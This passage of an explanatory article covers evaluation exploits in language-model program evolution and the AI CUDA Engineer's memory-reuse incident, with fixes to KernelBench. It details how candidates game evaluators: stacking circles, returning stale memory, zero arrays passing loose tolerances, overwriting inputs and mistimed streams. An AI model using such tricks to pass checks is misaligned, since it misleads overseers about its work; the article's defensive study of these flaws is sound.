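# Evaluation exploits found by language-model-driven program evolution

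## How does language-model program evolution work, and what does its evaluator do?

Program evolution searches for better computer programs by repeated trial. A large language model, a system that writes text and code in response to a prompt, rewrites an existing program. Other software, called the evaluator, then runs the new version and scores it, and the higher-scoring versions become the starting points for further rewriting. Researchers have applied the method to open problems in mathematics, scheduling in data centres and the low-level code that runs on graphics processors. Some results are in daily use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of one such system, describes a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

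The evaluator is the code, data and settings that run each proposed program, or candidate, and turn the outcome into a numerical score. An evaluation exploit occurs when a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task any better. In reinforcement learning, where software learns from numerical rewards, the same failure is usually called reward hacking.

### The loop

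A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has to run, but it can perform badly. The AlphaEvolve system, for example, accepts one-line functions that return a constant (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Comments in the code mark the blocks that the language model may change, and the rest stays fixed.

In each round, the controlling software picks a parent program from an archive of earlier candidates and their scores, usually favoring high scorers. It then builds a prompt from the parent's code and scores, a description of the task and a few other good programs. The language model replies with a changed version of the parent, often as a list of search-and-replace edits. The evaluator runs this new candidate and returns its scores. The code and scores then go into the archive, where a later round may pick the candidate as a parent. A search usually runs for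 hundreds to thousands of rounds, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026).

The language model need not learn during the search. In FunSearch, whose design later systems followed, the model was frozen throughout, so any progress was in the archive of programs.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to evolve one short function inside a fixed program. They found a larger cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python and drew millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files. By Novikov and colleagues' own comparison, AlphaEvolve handles up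 to hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source version, six days after AlphaEvolve was announced. ShinkaEvolve, also open source, comes from the company Sakana AI. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, designed it to use far fewer samples, partly by choosing parent programs more carefully and partly by rejecting near-duplicates.

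A 15-line function that returns a number has few ways to affect the code that scores it. Moving from short functions to whole files, with several hundred lines of unrestricted code, adds many more ways to do so and therefore more opportunities for exploits.

### What the evaluator checks

A standard test problem for these systems asks for 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, with no overlaps and with the sum of the radii as large as possible. A candidate is a program that outputs 26 centres and 26 radii. The evaluator has to check three things:

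- The program finishes in time and returns 26 centres and 26 positive radii.
- Every circle lies inside the square. For a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r, both x and y must lie between r and 1 − r.
- No two circles overlap. For each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres must be at least the sum of the two radii.

If every check passes, the evaluator returns the sum of the radii. Otherwise, it returns zero, or the system discards the candidate, as FunSearch does with invalid programs.

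Suppose a program places one circle of radius 0.30 at (0.30, 0.30) and another of radius 0.25 at (0.75, 0.75). Both fit in the square, and they do not overlap because their centres are 0.64 apart and their radii add up to only 0.55. That sum is the program's score. A rewrite that enlarges the second circle to radius 0.35 makes it extend past the edge of the square and scores zero. A rewrite that places two circles of radius 0.29 at (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) passes every check and scores 0.58, so it is more likely to be chosen as the parent of the next rewrite.

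Sharma's article introducing the system, *OpenEvolve* (Hugging Face, 2025), describes a run on the full problem. The score rose from about 1.87, for simple rings of circles, to 2.18 by generation 10 and 2.32 by generation 100. It ended at 2.634, after the evolved program had switched from placing circles by formula to calling a standard numerical optimiser. AlphaEvolve's best score was 2.6358.

Suppose the evaluator's author forgot the overlap check. A program could then stack all 26 circles at the centre of the square, each with radius 0.5. Every circle would lie inside the square, and the score would be 13.

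People who build these systems rely on the evaluator both to define the goal and to guard against the language model's mistakes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues present it as a guard against confabulation, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, and Novikov and colleagues make much the same claim for AlphaEvolve. The evaluator provides this protection only to the extent that its code matches the task. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They stress that the choice of verifier, their word for the checking code, is critical to the quality of the results, and AlphaEvolve's candidates did exploit gaps in some mathematical verifiers.

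### How one false score spreads

In program evolution, a false top score from a faulty test affects later programs as well as the one that received it. That program is likely to be chosen as a parent, in which case its code and score go into a prompt with an instruction for the language model to improve on it. The children tend to keep whatever produced the score.

One of ShinkaEvolve's rules for choosing parents ranks the programs by score and gives the program at rank r a chance proportional to 1/r^α, where α sets how strongly the search favours the top programs. Every program has the same chance when α = 0, and as α grows without limit the search always picks the best program, a strategy known as hill climbing. With α = 1 and an archive of the ten best programs, the top program is the parent 34% of the time, the second 17% and the tenth 3%.

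Nine of the ten programs produce valid circle packings with scores between 2.0 and 2.4. The tenth places its circles on top of one another and scores 13. We assume that its children also stack their circles, that each such child displaces the lowest-scoring valid program from the archive, and that valid parents have only valid children.

| Exploiting programs among the ten | Chance that the next parent is one of them |
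|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 8 | 93% |

On average, the first copy of the exploit appears after three rewrites, and exploits make up half the archive after eight and all of it after fourteen. If half the children lose the exploit, filling the archive takes about 27 rewrites, which is still a small part of a search that runs for hundreds. The size of the false score doesn't matter under this rule because only the ranking counts. An exploit with a false score of 2.5 would spread as fast as one with a false score of 13 as long as no legitimate program beat it, and it would look far less suspicious.

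Other rules for choosing parents slow the spread of an exploit. Lange and colleagues prefer one that weights each program by its score relative to the median, then divides that weight by one plus the number of children the program already has. The score component is capped, so even an extremely high score earns at most twice the weight of a median one. But each child that copies the exploit starts with no children, so its weight isn't reduced. Once exploits fill more than half the archive, the median is itself an exploit's score, and legitimate programs score far below it, so they get little weight. In Lange and colleagues' own tests, this rule did better than hill climbing, which improved quickly and then stalled, so designers have a reason to vary the parents they choose even when exploits aren't a concern.

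Many systems also divide the archive into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. This can keep a program with a false score from spreading for a while. But FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of the islands and refills each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands, so an exploit at the top of one island could easily be copied to others.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of a search meaningless. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured a similar effect. On a task to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput, the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them, and the evaluator accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs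 all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. The exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive in three of the 120 runs on the task. Selection can spread an exploit only after it appears in some candidate, and with one of the three search methods, all forty winning programs scheduled every transaction.

One program with a false score can affect the outcome of a run if it is chosen as a parent, because the winning program descends from only a few parents. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each across four frameworks, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. They traced each winning program back to its starting program and found that the chain had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests.

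### Exploits, overfitting and luck

A high score can mislead in three different ways, and the remedies differ.

An evaluation exploit relies on a flaw in the evaluator. The stacked circles do not solve the packing problem, but the evaluator does not detect this.

A program overfits when it does the task on the cases the evaluator tests but does worse on others. This can happen even if the evaluator has no bugs. Pelleriti and colleagues found clear examples in ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems from the Japanese programming site AtCoder. The search uses scores from a public set of cases, and a private set determines the final rating. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's private rating fell by 1,610 points although its public score rose, while OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems for which the researchers could compare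 public and private scores.

A program's score can depend partly on luck if it varies from one run to the next. Timings vary on a busy computer, as do results that depend on random numbers or a language model's answers. A search keeps the highest score, so it tends to keep lucky measurements, and the more candidates it scores, the luckier the best one is likely to be. When Lange and colleagues evolved programs that direct a language model through 30 competition mathematics questions, they ran each candidate three times on the full set, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

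A few checks can distinguish lucky scores, overfitting and exploits. Rerunning a program under the same evaluator tends to lower a lucky score, but not the score of an overfitted program or an exploit. New test cases expose overfitting but may not expose an exploit, since an evaluator that doesn't check for overlap will accept stacked circles whether the task is to pack 26 circles or 27. Exposing the exploit takes a corrected evaluator or a person who reads the code.

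The distinction between exploits and overfitting is not always clear. A program that stores the expected answers will fail on new cases, as an overfitted program does. Ishibashi and colleagues count this as a hack, which is reasonable because the program does not attempt the task even on the cases it passes. An overfitted program does attempt the task, but with settings that happen to suit the test cases.

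Pelleriti and colleagues found that the most common kind of edit in their runs was a change to numerical settings, not a new algorithm. If the retuned program really does the task better, its score is valid and the edit is not an exploit, even if it adds little to our understanding.

Overfitting, luck and exploits can all occur without intent. The first two result from selection on a limited or noisy measurement. An exploit can begin as an ordinary bug in a candidate program that happens to interact with a bug in the evaluator. Selection then favors that candidate if its score is high, regardless of how the score was obtained. A language model may also target a flaw deliberately, to whatever extent a model can act deliberately, but the code counts as an exploit either way.

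### History: faulty tests before language models

Evolutionary search exploited faulty tests long before language models could write code. Older systems randomly edited and recombined programs, then kept the variants that scored best on a fitness function, the older name for the scoring rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of unexpected results from such work. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests.

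Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program with a bug. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In the other case, which did more damage, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare against, the fitness function gave perfect scores to that program and all of its peers. The peers did not have to inherit the exploit, because the deletion affected every program's evaluation. Fixed blocks of code, like those AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use, would not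 by themselves have prevented this, because they stop a candidate from rewriting the evaluator's code but not from deleting a file that the evaluator needs.

Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got working repairs after changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour. GenProg had no language model or other component that could have understood what the tests were for.

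## What went wrong with the AI CUDA Engineer's speedup claims?

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a program-evolution system that writes GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones for some operations. By 22 February it had apologised, because some kernels had passed the correctness check without doing the calculation. They had returned a correct answer that was still in memory from an earlier calculation.

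### What Sakana announced

Most researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library that comes with ready-made kernels for common operations. A programmer who wants more speed can write a custom kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors directly, but few people can do this well. A custom kernel might do two operations in one pass, which avoids writing the intermediate result to memory and reading it back.

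*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four stages. First, a language model rewrites a piece of PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs. A model then translates the function into CUDA. The evaluator runs the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

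The third stage is the evolutionary search. Each prompt contains up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and a group of four language models proposes new ones in batches of four. The search tries 40 kernels per operation. In the last stage, the system archives successful kernels and retrieves those for similar operations to use as examples in later prompts.

Lange and colleagues tested the system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks, of which 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations, and 50 are whole network architectures. A kernel's score is its speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

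The launch claim, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), was that speedups over PyTorch were "as high as 10—100x" on common machine-learning operations. The paper's overall figures are much lower. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x across all 250. Only a few operations reached speedups of 50x or more.

Some large speedups are believable. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has only zeros off the diagonal. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix and does a complete multiplication. A kernel that just scales each row skips nearly all of that work, so the 57-fold speedup that Lange and colleagues list for this task could well be real.

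### How the claims came apart

Sakana had published the kernels' code, and several outsiders who ran it reported on X that they could not reproduce the speedups. One kernel that Sakana listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about 3 times slower. It also passed the correctness check only when PyTorch's reference code ran first.

Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the original code contained a subtle error, TechCrunch reported on 21 February. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which he thought should have made the company look again. The code error explains why the kernel was wrong, but the dependence on run order suggested that it had passed because of a fault in the evaluator.

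*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects published exploits against KernelBench and links this exploit to a Sakana kernel for multiplying triangular matrices, in which every entry on one side of the diagonal is zero. If that was the kernel listed with a speedup of 150, the figure should have raised doubts. A full product of two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and a kernel that skips all the zeros in two triangular ones still needs about n³/6, which saves only a factor of six. Lower-precision arithmetic could save more, but Lange and colleagues report that the language models had trouble using the specialised hardware for it. They also found PyTorch's matrix multiplication hard to beat, since it often relies on highly optimised code.

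Sakana seems to have responded in two steps. The paper is dated to the launch, but in it Sakana thanks the X user @main_horse for helping to uncover the problem, so the company must have edited it after outsiders began testing. In this version, Sakana admits to a memory exploit in "a small percentage of cases" and says the evaluator has been fixed, but still reports the median speedup of 1.52.

Sakana's second response, posted on X, went further. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of collected posts on a Japanese note-sharing site, reproduces the statement. Sakana wrote that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had changed the evaluator to remove "many" of the loopholes, no longer claiming to have removed them all. It also promised a revised paper and apologised to readers for its "oversight".

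*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) also shows the change. The original article mentions near the end that Sakana had thrown out some early results because they reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. A 24 February update above it quotes the apology and adds that outside analysis had failed to verify the speedups.

Neither response gives the number of kernels affected. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results showed a real gain closer to "the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times as fast. A follow-up paper in September 2025 revised the average speedup over 200 tasks down from 3.13 to 1.49 times, according to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying when a kernel is correct.

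### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

The code around a kernel uses PyTorch to allocate a block of GPU memory for the kernel's results. PyTorch's torch.empty function saves time by not clearing the block, which keeps whatever values it last held. PyTorch also keeps released blocks in a pool and reuses them, because that is faster than requesting new memory. A correct kernel overwrites every value in its block, so the old contents do no harm.

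This example uses two triangular matrices, the first with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3) and the second with rows (4, 0) and (5, 6). Their product has rows (4, 0) and (23, 18), which the computer stores as the array 4, 0, 23, 18. KernelBench's reference code multiplies the matrices and then sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. The table shows what happens to two blocks of memory, A and B, during the check.

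| Step | Block A | Block B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference multiplies the matrices. | 4, 0, 23, 18 | not in use | Documented |
| 2. The reference zeroes the entry above the diagonal and puts the result in a new block, which the evaluator keeps. | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 | Inferred |
| 3. PyTorch returns block A to the pool without erasing it. | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 | Documented in general, inferred for this block |
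| 4. The candidate asks for an empty block and receives block A. | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 | Documented in general, inferred for this block |
| 5. The candidate writes little or nothing and returns block A. | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 | Inferred for Sakana's kernel |
| 6. The evaluator compares the blocks and finds four matches. | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 | Documented |

The candidate does almost nothing, so it finishes almost at once, and the evaluator records it as correct and extremely fast. A candidate that computes only the first number also passes. It writes 4 over the 4 already there and leaves the other three numbers unchanged.

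Zhong and colleagues explain that PyTorch may give the candidate kernel the memory block that the reference code has just released, with its contents intact. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels and found this flaw in KernelBench's evaluator. A kernel that computed only part of its output could pass because it received a memory block that still held the output of the reference code, which had run just before.

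The earliest of the three accounts, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, was published on 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana's launch. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran its own kernel-writing agent on a modified KernelBench. The researchers report removing one result that was "way too fast". They believed torch.empty had given the candidate the memory used by the reference solution.

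Sakana's statement mentions only a "memory exploit", so the evidence that these accounts describe its kernel comes from the run-order result and Zhong and colleagues' attribution. The sources also don't fully explain the mechanism. They describe the candidate as receiving the reference's output, but the evaluator has to keep that output for the comparison, so a second copy of the answer must have existed. That copy probably came from step 2. The product of two such triangular matrices already has zeros above the diagonal, so the intermediate result that the reference discards is the complete answer. This would also explain why the exploit turned up on a triangular task. It remains unclear how much of its block the Sakana kernel wrote.

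Sakana wrote that the exploit let the system "avoid checking for correctness". If the steps above are right, the check did run and the numbers it compared were correct, but the candidate hadn't computed them.

### What the run-order test shows

Suppose the candidate runs first and its block of memory holds 7, 1, 0, 2 from an unrelated calculation. The candidate writes nothing and returns those four numbers. The reference then computes 4, 0, 23, 18, and none match. A correct kernel returns the right numbers whether it runs first or second, so a kernel that passes in only one order must depend on something the other program left behind. The tester can see this without understanding the kernel's code.

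The test can fail if the evaluator checks a kernel several times on the same inputs without restarting. Although the kernel runs first in each round, an answer from the first round may still be in the pool during the second, and the kernel could reuse it. Using new inputs for every round prevents this failure because the old answer is then wrong.

Any of several small changes to the evaluator would stop the exploit:

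- **Run the candidate first.** Baronio and colleagues made this change. On its own it leaves room for another exploit that Zhong and colleagues list, in which the candidate overwrites the inputs before the reference reads them. A candidate could set both matrices to zero and return four zeros. The reference would then multiply zeros and agree. Giving each program its own copy of the inputs closes that gap.
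- **Overwrite the free memory.** Before the candidate runs, the evaluator can fill the released blocks with a value that cannot be right, such as −1 in the example. A kernel that writes nothing then returns −1 four times and fails.
- **Use separate processes.** Zhong and colleagues' hardened evaluator runs the reference and the candidate as separate programs. Each has its own pool of memory, so the reference's answer never reaches the candidate.

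Looking for implausible speeds, as METR did, is a useful extra check but a weak substitute for these. A kernel that computed half its output and ran twice as fast would look like an ordinary success, so Sakana could not have found every affected kernel by removing the most extreme speedups.

### Evaluator, search or reporting?

Kernels could pass in this way only because the evaluator had a bug. Sakana may have inherited it from KernelBench, since Baronio and colleagues found the same flaw in that benchmark's code. In a post collected by Scrapbox, the X user @kyo_takano defended the company on roughly these grounds. He argued that the evaluator used matching outputs as a proxy for equivalent computations, and that an earlier result had passed the check because the kernel behaved unexpectedly. He considered the flaw unintended and detectable only after the fact.

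Sakana's statement puts more weight on the search, describing a system that "had found a way to 'cheat'". The search could have made the problem worse, since a kernel with a false speedup of 150 would have gone into the next prompt as the best example. Its code could also have reached prompts for similar operations through the archive, although no source reports that this happened.

But a false score didn't require the search. Lange and colleagues list a 112x speedup for a convolution task. That speedup came from the translation stage, before any evolution, and the prompt did not ask for speed. According to Zhong and colleagues, an array of zeros can pass this task. There is also no evidence that a language model deliberately exploited the memory pool, and leaving part of an output array unwritten is an ordinary bug.

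The comparison with METR suggests that the more serious failure was in checking and reporting. METR's agent also built new attempts on earlier ones chosen for their speedup, with up to 300 attempts per task, and it found what appears to be the same exploit. METR's researchers reviewed the solutions by hand and removed the spurious one before publication. They may have missed others, and they warned that some of their tasks were probably still flawed. Still, their review shows that the AI CUDA Engineer's exploit could have been caught after the search but before the announcement.

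Lange and colleagues say they tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code. If the reference ran first each time, the extra inputs would not have helped, because each reference run would have left the right answer for the new inputs in memory. Reading the code might not have helped much either, since a kernel with an indexing mistake doesn't look like an attempt to cheat. The company may have made a reasonable effort and still missed the problem. It lacked a check that did not share the evaluator's flaw, such as running the kernel before the reference or having someone else repeat the timing.

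In a harsher post, also reproduced on Scrapbox, AI researcher Shane Gu complained that Sakana had made a grand announcement without running even intuitive tests. His criticism is fair as applied to the headline claim, because a 150-fold speedup on an operation that PyTorch already does well called for an independent test before anyone advertised it.

The choice of headline figure made the error more damaging. Replacing one true speedup of 1/3 with a false one of 150 raises the mean over 250 tasks by 0.6 and moves the median by only one place in the ranking, but it makes the maximum 150. Sakana's evaluator had accepted 17,481 kernels across all tasks. If one in a thousand had used the exploit, that would be about 17 kernels, too few to affect the median much but enough to fill the top of a leaderboard. The exploit could therefore occur in "a small percentage of cases" across the archive and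 still account for a large share of the results that a company would choose to advertise.

Sakana also released the accepted kernels as a "verified" dataset and proposed using them to train other language models, but it had verified them with the same kind of check that the memory exploit had bypassed.

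## How were the tests for GPU code repaired?

The memory exploit in Sakana's kernels could be fixed with a small change, such as running the candidate before the reference. But KernelBench had other flaws, and many were in the tasks themselves, which reordering the runs does not fix. Researchers first filtered out the bad tasks and then rewrote them. By 2026 they were building stricter benchmarks, including one that scores kernels against the chip's physical limits.

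### What KernelBench checks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) has 250 tasks in three levels: single operations (Level 1), sequences of three to six operations (Level 2), and whole network architectures (Level 3). Each task includes PyTorch code and a function that generates its inputs. The evaluator compares the submitted program's outputs with those of the PyTorch code on five random inputs, then times both programs over repeated runs.

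The comparison has to allow for rounding errors. With KernelBench's settings, it accepts the candidate's number c in place of the reference's number r if

|c − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|.

If r is 100, anything from 98.99 to 101.01 passes.

The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If 200 of the 250 kernels are correct and 50 of those beat PyTorch, fast_0 is 80% and fast_1 is 20%. A false speedup of 150 times adds no more to fast_1 than a true one of 1.1 times, so extreme values distort this score less than they would an average or a maximum. A search that ranks its candidates by raw speedup loses that protection.

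### Weak points in the tasks and the timing

The fixed part of the tolerance is too loose when the correct values are small. An array of zeros passes if every correct value r satisfies |r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|, which holds when none is larger than about 0.0101. Softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1, meets this condition when the list is long. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a KernelBench task that applies softmax to 393,216 numbers. The average output is about 0.0000025, and the tolerance is four thousand times larger. A kernel that returns only zeros passes every official trial of this task.

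Other tasks have outputs that hardly depend on the input. METR's example is mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n fractions that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/3 without reading x is therefore correct for every list of three numbers, and no test on lists of that length could reject it. Another example is relu(x − 2), which is zero for every x below 2 because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

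Some outputs are predictable only because the inputs are random. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.0003. A kernel that always returns 0.5 would pass the test but be wrong on most real data. METR found this problem in loss functions and in tasks that average over large arrays.

A kernel's speedup also depends on the PyTorch code it is compared with. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer, lists a kernel for layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. On an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU, the kernel ran 12.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but it took more than five times as long as the same PyTorch code optimised by PyTorch's compiler (a speedup of 0.18).

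KernelBench tests each kernel on a single input size. Ouyang and colleagues chose this because the fastest kernel for an operation depends on the size and type of the data. But a kernel can pass even if it is wrong for every other size. GPU kernels usually split their work into blocks of a fixed size and need extra code for any data left over at the edge. KernelBench's sizes tend to divide evenly, as Du and colleagues point out, so that extra code usually doesn't run.

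The timing had two faults of its own. First, the measurements included the time taken to start each kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, reports that dozens of tasks finished in microseconds, so the starting time could outweigh the calculation. If starting takes 10 microseconds and two kernels then compute for 3 and 1, the measured times are 13 and 11, and the kernel that computes three times as fast appears only 18% faster. Second, GPU work can run in separate queues, called CUDA streams. If a kernel put its work in one stream while the timer measured another, the timer could stop before the work was done. METR discarded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably.

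### Filtering out the bad tasks

METR had begun removing tasks on these grounds by February 2025. It dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, almost exactly the range in which an array of zeros passes. It also dropped tasks whose outputs barely changed with the random seed or were nearly uniform along one axis of the array. It kept some tasks by varying the network's weights, so that a kernel could not store and reuse an earlier answer. METR reports that it removed 45 of the 250 tasks, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports 43.

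Sakana adopted similar rules in September 2025 and added one for wasteful baselines. Lange and colleagues applied the filter to the 200 tasks in the first two levels. The right-hand column shows how many tasks they marked under each rule. They marked many tasks under more than one rule.

| What the rule looks for | Threshold | Tasks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs near zero | All outputs between −0.01 and 0.01 | 9 |
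| Outputs that vary too little | Standard deviation below 0.01 across random weights and inputs | 19 |
| Outputs too uniform along an axis | No figure given | 26 |
| Inputs with too little effect | Output varies by less than 0.01 across random inputs | 22 |
| Wasteful baseline | Judgement of a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74 |

Sakana then ran a newer version of its search on all 200 tasks. This filter lowered the average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 by excluding the 88 tasks it marked, so the second average is not a corrected measurement of the same kernels. If both figures are ordinary means, the speedup on those 88 tasks averaged about 5.2.

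Some of the speedups that Sakana excluded may have been legitimate, so the drop can't all be attributed to cheating. Of the 88 tasks, 62 failed only the rule about wasteful baselines, which has no numerical threshold. The language model applied that label to 63 of the 100 tasks in Level 2, which tests whether a kernel can save work by merging several operations.

Lange and colleagues also describe false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and the two kernels they print as examples lie at the ends of that range. The faster one, at 124 times, belongs to a task that applies softmax to a single number. Softmax produces fractions that add up to 1, so the result is always 1. The kernel's code contains a complete convolution, a long calculation over the input, but never uses the result and writes a constant instead. A compiler normally deletes unused calculations, which would explain the speed. The answer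 is right for every input of that shape. The fault is in the task, which asks for a lot of work that cannot affect the answer.

### The diagonal-matrix kernel

The slower of the two examples, at 51 times PyTorch's speed, is for the diagonal-matrix task on which Sakana's February system had reported 57. A small case shows where the time goes. Take the diagonal matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and multiply it by the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 6). A full multiplication computes each of the four entries from two products:

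- 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2
- 2 × 4 + 0 × 6 = 8
- 0 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 15
- 0 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 18

That takes eight multiplications and four additions, and half of the products are zero. Doubling the first row and tripling the second gives the same answer with four multiplications.

For n × n matrices, the full method takes n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions, while scaling the rows takes n² multiplications. At n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications against 17 million, a factor of 4,096. The measured speedup is much smaller because the row-scaling kernel spends most of its time reading and writing a whole matrix.

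Lange and colleagues classify this under exploiting kernels because the PyTorch baseline does not use broadcasting, PyTorch's built-in way of scaling rows. They have a point, since anyone who knew about broadcasting could have got most of the gain in one line of PyTorch, so the figure of 51 is weak evidence of skill in writing GPU code. Ouyang and colleagues viewed such gains differently. They counted using sparsity (skipping the zeros in a matrix) among the algorithmic improvements they hoped language models would find.

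Their view seems better for this kernel, because an exploit scores well without doing the task any better, whereas this kernel does the task better than the code it replaced. Someone whose program contained the wasteful version would save the time. The problem is how people describe the result. "51 times faster than this PyTorch code" is true, but "51 times faster than PyTorch" suggests that PyTorch has no better way of doing the job.

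The printed kernel has a real bug, though it has little to do with the speedup. It handles columns in blocks of 128 and writes zeros where a block extends past the edge of the matrix. The matrix is stored row by row, so the position just past the end of one row is the start of the next. The kernel can therefore overwrite correct numbers whenever the width is not a multiple of 128. A test that uses only one width, itself a multiple of 128, cannot reveal this.

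### Varied inputs and better tasks

Sakana's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, runs each kernel with several input sizes, sets of starting weights and random seeds. One linear-layer task, for instance, has a configuration with 128 input features and 10 outputs and another with 4,096 of each. The tolerance is 0.00001, a thousandth of KernelBench's. KernelBench tests only the forward pass, which computes the network's output. The new benchmark also tests the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight affected the error.

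This care led to a much smaller benchmark, with nine operations in place of 250 tasks. Speedups were smaller too. On most tasks the forward kernels reached at most about 2.5 times PyTorch's speed, and several backward kernels gained 20% or less. When Lange and colleagues tried the kernels on sizes that the search had not used, those for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer lost some of their advantage because they had overfitted to the search sizes, not because they had exploited the tests.

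Testing on a GPU is slow, so Sakana added a faster check before it. Three language-model verifiers read each proposed kernel and look for compilation errors, bad memory access and wrong numerical results. In each round the search proposes eight kernels, and the four with the most votes go on to the GPU. After Sakana tuned the prompts on 30 kernels for each kind of error, the verifiers' accuracies were 0.82 for compilation, 0.80 for memory and 0.73 for numerical results.

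Half of each set was faulty, so guessing would score 0.5. With only 30 kernels, an accuracy of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.86, and the scores may also be inflated when the verifiers are tested on the same kernels used for tuning. It is encouraging that the tuned prompts kept their accuracy on new kernels, but there were only about 20 of these. The verifiers do seem to save GPU time, since the proportion of valid forward kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. They would be a poor defence against exploits, because they look for wrong results and a kernel that returns the right constant does not produce one.

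KernelBench's developers preferred to repair tasks and replaced them only when they found no other fix. They resized the tasks in the first two levels so that each runs for 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100, long enough that startup time no longer matters. The ReLU task's running time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. In Level 2, they reordered operations that cancelled one another out, including a softmax that came after an average and so always produced ones. In Level 3, they changed recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, so that they stored none of it between calls.

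They also added a function, rand_mix, that draws inputs from several distributions, some of which include negative numbers or occasional very large ones. It is optional, and the benchmark's default settings don't use it.

Enlarging the tasks can make the timing more reliable but the correctness check weaker, unless the tolerance changes as well. The average softmax output is one divided by the length of the list, so the outputs fall further below the tolerance as the list gets longer. Du and colleagues found that the check could miss an error of up to 39% of the correct value on a list of 64 numbers, and an error 2,500 times as large as the correct value on a list of 393,216.

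### Comparing speeds with the limits of the chip

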